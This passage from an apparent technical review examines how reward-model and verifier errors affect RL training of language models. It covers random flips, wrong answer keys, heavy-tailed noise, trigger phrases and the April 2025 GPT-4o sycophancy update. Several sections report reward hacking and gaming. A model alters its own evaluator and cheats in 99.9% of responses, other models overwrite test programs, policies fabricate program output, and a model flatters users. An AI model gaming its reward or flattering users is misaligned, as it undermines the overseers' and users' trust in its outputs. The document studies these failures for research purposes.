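| One test for all responses to a problem | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Both models lost less from flips shared by a whole group than from flips that affected single responses, though most of these settings had only one or two training runs.

GRPO's comparison within groups explains part of the difference. With shared flips, the average update is the clean update multiplied by $(1-q) - q = 1-2q$, which equals $J$. Separate flips often cause an update where there should be none. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong and each verdict independently has a 10% chance of flipping, the verifier has a 57% chance of accepting at least one. The resulting updates cancel out on average, but they make each training step less reliable.

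Lv and colleagues assumed the opposite. They flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected that flipping them for single responses would only slow convergence and barely affect the final result. They didn't test this, and their PPO setup doesn't compare responses within a group, so each view could be right for its own algorithm.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object to idealising reward errors as random flips. Practical verifiers are usually deterministic, so a wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time.

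Zhu and Kang examined a maths dataset that earlier researchers had used as evidence that training works even when every label is wrong. Its labels were supposedly incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the labels were actually correct. They removed these and trained the same model on the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with clean training, and about the same as when the reward only required a boxed answer. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10%.

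This is consistent with the results on random flips, because a wrong key is a different kind of error. It rejects every right answer to its question, so the false negative rate there is 100% and $J$ equals $-f_+$. It also accepts one wrong answer, here a mistake that the model is prone to make. Averaging over questions can hide this. If 10% of the keys are wrong, the overall $J$ is still between 0.8 and 0.9, but every training pass pushes the model toward wrong answers on the affected questions.

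When every answer key is wrong, $J$ is negative or zero on every question, yet the model's single-attempt accuracy still rose above its starting level. The model probably learned the answer format, which all rewarded responses shared, since the wrong answers followed no common rule it could learn. Replacing the labels with random whole numbers did more harm, taking accuracy below the starting level. Almost no response matches such a label, so $J$ is about zero and the theory predicts aimless drift, which in practice destroyed abilities the model already had.

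Errors in real datasets also harm training. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found faults in 372 of them. Training on the original examples instead of the corrected versions lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models.

A positive average $J$ seems to prevent the worst outcome. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families with test suites that accept too many faulty programs but still separate correct programs from faulty ones on average. The share of faulty programs among the accepted ones didn't grow in any family and shrank in one. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks identifiable in advance, and this can't be seen from the overall $J$.

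### Independent errors with heavy tails

The conclusions about model A all depend on errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if large errors are common enough, optimisation can increase the error without improving true quality, even when the two are independent. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

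An error $z$ has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{tx}P(z > x)$ grows without limit for every positive $t$. Suppose that someone accepts only responses whose score $r^* + z$ is above a threshold, then keeps raising the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to the average of all responses under these conditions:

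- The error and the true reward are independent.
- The true reward has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail. When the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.
- The tail of the true reward is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of $x$, meaning that $x^{k}P(r^* > x)/P(z > x)$ goes to zero for some $k$ above 1.

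For example, suppose the true reward is standard normal and the error follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail shrinks like $1/x^3$. The expected true reward is then about 0.4 for a response that scores 10, 0.2 for one that scores 20, and 0.04 for one that scores 100. With normal errors of the same variance, it would be 2.5, 5 and 25. With the heavy-tailed errors, a score of 100 almost certainly comes from a very large error, and the response is probably ordinary.

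A KL penalty doesn't rule this out. If the score has a heavy tail and a finite average, a policy arbitrarily close to the starting policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score by very occasionally producing enormous scores. Suppose that one response in a billion scores above 1,000, as with a tail of $1/x^3$. Raising the combined probability of these responses to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score, at a KL of only about 0.15. If the scores were standard normal, the same change would require a KL of about 5,000. This theorem doesn't need independence, but it proves only that such policies exist, not that training will find them.

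Reward models don't seem to meet the tail condition. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. A smaller reward model's scores on 30,000 strings of random text also looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, on strings that Llama would almost never write. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

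The evidence is incomplete because a sample of 16,000 reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000, and because a light-tailed score is strong evidence, but not proof, that the error is light-tailed too. Verifiers don't have this particular problem because a reward of 0 or 1 has no tail.

### Noise that depends on quality

Light-tailed errors aren't enough if the amount of noise varies with the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a variance of 4, and all others get no error. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. They are also random by the definition used so far, because nothing about a response except its true reward affects them.

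Selection still fails, because about 99.8% of the responses that score above 4 come from the noisy middle band, where true reward is at most 1. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses goes to 1, because selection still favours the top of the band. Kwa and colleagues state that it goes to 0, but their conclusion still holds, since with a perfect reward model the average would keep rising with the threshold.

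A reward model could plausibly have this flaw if excellent and terrible responses are easy to recognise and mediocre ones are hard to judge. The guarantee for model A therefore requires an error that is light-tailed and fully independent of the true reward. Under those two conditions, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper bound.

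In Gao and colleagues' study, the policies' gold scores eventually fell as optimisation continued. One explanation Kwa and colleagues consider is that the reward models in that study had heavier tails than the open ones they tested. They think it more likely that the errors depended on the true reward, because policies optimised for high scores may pick up features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

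## How optimisation acts on systematic reward errors

A systematic error can be too rare to show in a reward model's accuracy and still ruin a policy. Selecting responses for high scores also selects the ones that trigger the error, so the error becomes more common as optimisation pressure rises.

### A reward model with one rare flaw

Model A, the 75% accurate reward model with normal noise, brought more true reward at every n. Model B is a hypothetical reward model with the same accuracy. It ranks ordinary responses slightly better than model A does, but it gives its top score to any response that contains a trigger, such as a long list of made-up references. The 1% of the policy's responses that contain the trigger have a true reward 3 standard deviations below that of the average ordinary response.

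Model B's accuracy on random pairs of the policy's responses is:

| Pair | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary responses | 0.99² = 98.01% | 76.5% | 74.98% |
| One ordinary, one with the trigger | 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% | almost never | 0.00% |
| Two with the trigger | 0.01² = 0.01% | 50% | 0.005% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **75.0%** |

Model B's 76.5% accuracy on ordinary pairs implies, by the arcsine formula, a correlation of $\sin(0.265\pi) \approx 0.74$ between score and true reward, compared with 0.71 for model A. Only about 2% of pairs can reveal the flaw, so a benchmark of 1,000 pairs would contain about 20 of them, among the roughly 250 pairs that model B ranks wrongly. Fixing the flaw would raise the accuracy by only 2 points.

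In best-of-n, the chance that none of the n responses has the trigger is $0.99^n$. The reward model then picks an ordinary response, and the average gain is $0.74\,m_n$, where $m_n$ is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. If any response has the trigger, model B picks it and the true reward is −3:

$$\text{gain}(n) = 0.99^n \times 0.74\,m_n \;-\; 3\,(1 - 0.99^n)$$

For n = 16, this is 0.851 × 1.31 − 3 × 0.149, or about 0.67.

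| n | Chance of no trigger | Gain if there is no trigger | Model B's average gain | Model A's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 1.31 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 52.6% | 1.73 | −0.51 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 7.6% | 2.09 | −2.61 | 2.00 |

Model B's gain peaks at about 0.74 with nine samples and turns negative after a little over 40. Its score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score won't see the decline.

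A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that model B gives the trigger a score of 5, which only about one ordinary response in 9,000 exceeds. As before, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Responses with the trigger | True reward with model B | True reward with model A |
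|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | +0.19 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 38% | −0.50 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | 85% | −2.26 | +2.00 |

The strong penalty keeps the trigger rare, but it also gives up most of the possible gain.

A rarer trigger delays the damage. If one response in 10,000 contained the trigger, best-of-n would need about 6,900 samples for an even chance of finding it. Training can reach such a trigger sooner than you would expect from that figure, because a run may sample over 100,000 responses and each reward for the trigger makes it more probable. Whether the policy learns to produce the trigger also depends on what else it is learning.

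### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in gold scores when they optimised policies against small reward models. They described the curves with two formulas, in which $R$ is the gain in gold score and $d$ is the square root of the KL from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

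The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how much the policy gains early on, and $\beta$ how soon the gain turns into a loss. Both have different values for each method. For best-of-n, the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 at a KL of 4, or about 150 samples, and falls back to zero at a KL of 16. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

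Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its prediction for 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't raise it at any given KL, so its effect was much like stopping training sooner.

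Independent normal noise never makes the true reward fall, so it can't produce these curves. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

Model B fits this explanation but not the formula. The formula predicts that gain divided by $d$ is linear in $d$. For Model B, this ratio is 0.77, 0.49, −0.29 and −1.22 at $d$ = 0.80, 1.35, 1.78 and 2.13, so it falls faster as $d$ grows. A real reward model probably has many flaws of different sizes and frequencies, which would smooth the curve.

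Kwa and colleagues later showed that independent noise can also make optimisation fail if its tail is heavy enough. The policy also matters more than the 2022 results of Gao and colleagues suggested. They found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL. But Gupta and Joshi describe a later experiment in which only two of eight models learned to overwrite the test program, though all eight were trained in a setting that allowed it.

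Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward actively, and warned that their formulas might fail once policies could. Gupta and Joshi report such a case, in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could alter its own evaluator. Its early attempts failed and became less frequent, then returned and succeeded, a pattern that a formula with a single smooth peak doesn't describe. By the end, the model cheated in 99.9% of its responses and solved 1.2% of the problems.

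### Delay, plateau and collapse

Gold-model experiments can't isolate one flaw, because nobody knows all the flaws of a learned reward model. Egashira and colleagues instead took a verifier that was always right and added one known error at a time. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four responses per question. At the difficulty used, both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the correct verifier.

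The table gives the accuracy of single attempts on 500 fresh questions after training:

| Error added to the verifier | Outcome | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ideal | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | Delay | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain equation format | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
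| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

In a delay, accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends at a similar level. The term only loosely describes the OLMo run in which half of the right answers were rejected, because its accuracy was still 13.5 points behind at the end.

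In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every response by about step 50. Responses to the same question then earned the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from. The stall also reduced the share of questions OLMo could answer correctly within 16 attempts, from at least 75.8% before training to 68.2% with the looser tolerance of 100%.

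In a collapse, the policy loses the ability it had. The two trigger words had such different effects because "python" changed how the policies answered the sum, whereas "Certainly" only added an opening word to their usual working. To include "python", the policies wrote a short program, which nothing executed, and made up its output. For the sum above, one response gave the output as −33.054, when the answer is 79.637.

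The theory of random errors doesn't predict this collapse from the verifier's initial error rates. A verifier that never rejects a correct answer has a $J$ of 1 minus its false positive rate. If the trigger is rare at first, $J$ starts close to 1, which should mean fast learning. But as the policy adopts the trigger, the false positive rate rises and $J$ falls towards zero.

The outcomes were the same with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they changed with the kind of policy. When the verifier accepted near misses, an instruction-tuned Qwen model collapsed at every tolerance except 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them did not push it to improve.

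The effect of a systematic error also depends on how consistently it occurs. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, neither base model fully collapsed, and Qwen's accuracy fell and then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, training was close to ideal. This is probably because a wrong answer with the trigger received 0.8 or 0.5 on average, while a right answer always received 1, a difference that disappears if the trigger works every time.

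### What comes with the trigger

The difference between "Certainly" and "python" suggests that a trigger's effect depends on the behaviour that accompanies it. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i), \qquad A^*(y_i) = \frac{r^*_i - \mathrm{mean}(r^*)}{\mathrm{std}(r^*)}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage each response would get from a correct verifier, compared with the other responses to the same question. Suppose one of four responses is right. Its advantage is 1.73, and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. If the trigger occurs in the right response and one wrong one, the trigger's conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = 0.58. If the trigger occurs only in one wrong response, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A positive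 value means responses with the trigger are right more often than those without it.

To test the measure, they sampled 10,240 responses from untrained OLMo and listed three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 copies of the model, each with a verifier that accepted any response containing one particular phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
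|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Correct steps worded to include the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | The same |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeating the prompt without answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Correct answers without the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau even when they were rare, because they spread along with right answers. Once every response contained the phrase, correctness no longer affected the reward. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were frequent, but rare ones disappeared before they did any harm.

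The phrase "let me verify" disappeared during training even though wrong answers containing it earned full reward. Egashira and colleagues point out that right answers didn't reinforce the phrase. Right answers were also several times as common as the phrase at the start, so they probably shaped the policy before it could.

The results for the four phrases don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. A product of −0.8% went with the best result and −1.7% with the worst, while both positive products led to moderate losses. Advantage and frequency therefore have to be considered separately. The results also come from one run per phrase, and "rare" here means one response in 20, so the results are little evidence about a trigger as uncommon as model B's.

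### A smaller error that does more harm

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it covered only one side of the right answer instead of extending equally far above and below it. The one-sided verifier wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, so it was the better verifier by any count of errors. But both policies did worse with it than with the two-sided verifier, especially OLMo.

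An invented example shows how this could happen. Let the right answer be 1,000 and let the policy's answers scatter around whatever it aims for, with a standard deviation of 50:

| Range accepted | Accepted if the policy aims for 1,000 | Accepted if it aims for 1,050 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,100 | 95% | 84% |
| 1,000 to 1,100 | 48% | 68% |

The policy earns the most reward by aiming for the right answer when the range is two-sided, but it earns more by aiming too high when the range is one-sided. Egashira and colleagues likewise suggest that one-sided error trains the policy to over- or underestimate. The number of errors therefore matters less than whether they move the highest-reward answer away from the right one.

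### False positives and false negatives

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, tested whether over-reward or under-reward does more harm when the average error size is the same. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with known answers and deliberately introduced errors into the correct rewards. They independently controlled the average error size, the balance between over-reward and under-reward, and how closely the rewards followed the policy's most common answer. With the average error size held constant, final accuracy rose as they shifted the balance from over-reward to under-reward.

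Their explanation is that under-reward weakens the push towards right answers, whereas over-reward pushes the policy towards wrong ones. A group of eight responses, only one of them right, shows the difference under GRPO:

- With a correct verifier, the right response has an advantage of 2.65.
- If the verifier rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.
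- If the verifier also accepts a wrong response, the right and the wrong one each have an advantage of 1.73, and training reinforces both equally.

As shown earlier, random false positives do more harm than random false negatives until the policy is mostly right, after which false negatives do more harm. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a 50% rate of either random error gave a $J$ of 0.5. Qwen ended 1.9 points lower with false positives than with false negatives, but OLMo ended 7.4 points lower with false negatives.

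The asymmetry holds more reliably for systematic errors, because a policy that learns to avoid a false negative still has to answer correctly. Egashira and colleagues tested this with the verifier mentioned earlier, which rejected correct answers written in English. It rejected nearly all correct answers at first, but both models still improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

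Avoiding a false negative can still have side effects. A model that switches to Chinese because the verifier rejects English answers doesn't help users who want English. Errors can also interact. When the verifier both rejected English answers and accepted "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the word. Its training was only delayed, whereas OLMo collapsed completely.

Tan and colleagues were mainly interested in policies that grade themselves. One way to do this is to count the most common answer in a group of responses as right. Suppose five of eight responses share a wrong answer, two are right, and one has a different wrong answer. The method rewards the five and rejects the two, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong. If the most common answer is right, every reward is right. The errors therefore occur when the policy is most confident in a wrong answer, and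 training makes it more confident in that answer. In Tan and colleagues' runs, the errors grew over time and shifted towards over-reward.

### A systematic error that did little harm

Experimenters invented or added all the errors discussed so far. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines errors already present in a widely used set of tests. It is also preregistered, meaning its author fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

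The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. One group of runs used the original tests for rewards, about three per task, and another used a stricter set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and 400 training steps. The original tests make systematic errors because they accept the same wrong program every time the policy writes it.

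The original tests inflated training reward by 8.37 points compared with the strict tests. On 292 new tasks, however, the runs with strict tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The whole interval is within the preregistered limit of 1.5 points for a harmless difference.

The false positives influenced training. They were concentrated on 77 tasks, where they made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. In 11.9% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive according to the strict tests. However, the policy didn't learn to produce more of them. The untrained models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong output, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* concludes that the tests selected existing mistakes rather than introducing new ones.

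A plausible reason is that the tests' errors, though systematic, had no common trigger, so the policy couldn't easily exploit them. The word "python" worked on every arithmetic question, so each success reinforced a habit that also earned reward on the next question. An incorrect program that passes three tests for one task usually earns no reward on another. Even on the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different.

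The result has limits. Both groups of runs improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks, compared with about 70 points in the arithmetic experiments, so there was little improvement for bad tests to spoil. Models of about a billion parameters from two other families showed no growth in false positives over 800 steps, but for one family the study would probably have missed a four-point rise. Larger models and longer programs could create more opportunities to exploit bad tests.

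Language models used as judges have flaws that are much easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a judge that tended to accept typical opening phrases, until 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. In a third experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and did not exploit the other two. A short training run without visible exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

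### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Exploitable errors have also affected a released model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

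The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI says that such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The trigger here was agreeableness, which any policy that can write a polite reply can produce.

A small change in the weights given to different reward signals can reverse what training rewards. Suppose the main signal lowers the score of an agreeable but worse response by 0.5 points, and user ratings raise it by 0.8. If the ratings have 30% of the weight, the response loses 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.11 points overall, and training discourages it. At 45%, it gains about 0.09 points, and training encourages it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published no weights.

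OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. The update generally did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users was also positive, but it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward, so it was likely to share the bias and make the error look like an improvement. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called that the wrong decision.

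The account is OpenAI's early assessment of its own update, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

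## How well accuracy predicts the trained model

Researchers have trained policies against dozens of reward models to find out whether the more accurate ones produce better policies. Accuracy identifies very poor reward models but is a weak guide for choosing between decent ones. Most of the evidence comes from small groups of reward models, so the published correlations are much less certain than they look.

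### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen and colleagues built ten reward models from the same language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the same pool of about 112,000 preference pairs. The models differed only in the share of training labels that the experimenters flipped at random. Each model in turn served as the gold model, whose scores count as the true reward, while the other nine were tested as imperfect substitutes, for a total of 90 pairings.

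For each pairing, accuracy is the share of *RewardBench* response pairs that the tested model ranks as the gold model does. The outcome is the share of the possible gain that a policy achieves:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the tested model, and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ is the policy optimised against the gold model with the same settings. If optimising against the gold model raises the gold score from 1 to 3 and optimising against the tested model raises it from 1 to 2.2, the share is 0.6. The share is negative if optimising against the tested model lowers the gold score.

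Wen and colleagues measured outcomes on 2,733 prompts, using best-of-n with 1,280 samples and PPO without a KL penalty. The correlations between accuracy and outcome were:

| Measure of correlation | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman (agreement between the two rankings) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson (closeness to a straight line) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall (agreement on the order of two pairings) | 0.66 | 0.47 |

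Kendall's correlation is the easiest to interpret. If someone picks two of the 90 pairings at random, the one with the higher accuracy has the better outcome about 83% of the time in best-of-n and 73% in PPO, compared with 50% by chance.

A developer mostly wants to know whether the most accurate reward model is the best choice. For each gold model, Wen and colleagues took the most accurate of the nine other models and found where its policy ranked. They then averaged one divided by that rank, which gave 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. This average would be 1 if the most accurate model's policy always ranked first, 0.5 if it always ranked second, and 0.31 if someone chose the model at random.

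Outcomes also varied widely between reward models of similar accuracy. If their errors were independent normal noise, accuracy alone would determine the outcome, so this variation must have another source.

### How certain the correlations are

The usual confidence interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ independent observations uses Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

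Suppose a study of 13 reward models finds a correlation of 0.4. Then $z$ is 0.42 and its standard error is 0.32, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from −0.20 to 1.04. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, which is too wide to show whether the benchmark is useless or very good.

The 90 pairings look like a much larger sample, but they aren't independent. Each reward model appears in 18 of them. Accuracy is also the same whichever model of a pair counts as gold, so there are only 45 different comparisons behind the 90 accuracies. The ten models even share mistakes, because the labels flipped for a lightly corrupted model were flipped for the more corrupted ones too. The real uncertainty probably lies between these two extremes:

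| | Interval for 90 independent observations | Interval for ten |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.94 |
| PPO, 0.61 | 0.46 to 0.73 | −0.03 to 0.90 |

A second set of PPO runs confirms that the narrower intervals understate the uncertainty. Wen and colleagues later varied the KL penalty with the same ten reward models. With no penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment, which also had no penalty. It was 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with one of 0.10. They suggest that a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable and its results easier to predict. That is plausible, but the improvement isn't much larger than the gap between the two results without a penalty.

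A correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ. Flipping labels produces models of very different quality, which makes a relationship easy to see. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on growing portions of the data. These models agreed with each other more, and the correlation in best-of-n was much lower than for a set of reward models of different sizes.

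The effect of a narrower range is easy to calculate. Suppose the correlation is 0.75 across a wide range of reward models. If a developer considers only models whose accuracies are half as spread out, and the scatter in outcomes stays the same, the correlation falls to

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{1 - 0.75^2 + (0.75 \times 0.5)^2}} \approx 0.49$$

Developers who choose between the top few models on a leaderboard are in this position, usually with an even narrower range.

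### Which test pairs predict the outcome best

Wen and colleagues also tried a test set with five responses per prompt instead of two. This raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The clearer benefit was that the results varied less than half as much when they redrew the responses.

For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt usually helped more than having more prompts. One reason is that it gives more pairs of responses to the same prompt. Ten responses form 20 such pairs when split evenly between two prompts, but only five when split evenly among five. The advantage shrank as the test set grew. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of noisy comparisons that annotators could make, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n but made little difference for PPO.

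The quality of the test responses also mattered, in different ways for the two methods. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the chosen response came from the middle of the gold ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it did so when the chosen response came from the top and the rejected one from the middle. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises harder and pushes the policy towards responses that the gold model ranks highly, so the reward model has to be accurate on those. Taking all the test responses from the policy itself did not consistently improve the prediction.

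Accuracy predicted outcomes less well when it was measured on different prompts. In best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt reached at most 0.34. A single average over all domains can therefore mislead someone who needs a reward model for one of them. In PPO, even accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with the maths outcome. Wen and colleagues suggest that the types of prompt influence each other in PPO, where one policy learns from all of them. When they had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts without changing their meaning, the correlation with PPO outcomes fell steadily, while the correlation with best-of-n outcomes was less affected.

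Calibration error, an alternative to accuracy, predicted the outcome very poorly, with a correlation of only 0.17 in best-of-n and 0.06 in PPO. It measures the gap between how often a reward model is right and how often it should be right according to the Bradley-Terry formula, given its score differences.

### Random label errors that become patterns

All the label errors in this experiment were random, yet some policies overoptimised. As optimisation pressure rose in best-of-n, gold scores hardly fell when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but declined noticeably for nearly all the tested models when it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, even at similar levels of accuracy. Independent normal noise can't cause such a decline, so Wen and colleagues suspect more complex effects.

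A likely reason is that a reward model generalises from its labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 rare properties, each of which distinguishes the two responses in only five pairs, and the correct labels always count against the property. If someone flips 15% of all labels at random, each property has a 2.7% chance that at least three of its five labels are wrong. A reward model that follows the majority would then learn to favour about 27 of the properties by mistake. Each of these preferences is a systematic error that applies to every new response with the property, even though no annotator was biased.

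In the 15% case, the flipped labels belonged to the gold model, so the decline shows that the reward models disagreed systematically, but not that the responses got worse by any independent standard.

An earlier experiment with robots shows the damage more directly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 labelled pairs of simulated robot movements. The true reward was known and supplied the labels, so they could check whether a robot trained on the learned reward did its task:

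| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the rewards as intended, and the failures came from errors in the rewards.

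Tien and colleagues attribute the failure to causal confusion, meaning that the reward model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the training data but doesn't make it good. In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward as the spoon's position minus the mouth's position decreased, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance between them. The difference and the distance agree as long as the spoon is in front of the face. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the difference becomes negative, and the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the patient's head. The test pairs came from the same kind of data as the training pairs, so accuracy couldn't reveal the mistake.

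In experiments by Tien and colleagues, noisy labels made accuracy a worse predictor of policy quality. When they drew labels from the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always preferring the better movement, accuracy on new pairs was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse. Flipping 10% of labels at random also harmed the policies while accuracy stayed high. By a separate measure of distance between reward functions, the rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward in situations like those in the training data, and further from it in the situations that the trained policies reached.

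These reward models were small networks that took measurements such as joint angles as input, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. But the experiment shows that a reward model can be over 90% accurate on new pairs while the model trained with it fails almost completely, and that random label noise can contribute to this failure.

### Nine reward models judged by users

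Gold-model experiments do not involve the people a policy is meant to serve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and tested it against real users' votes.

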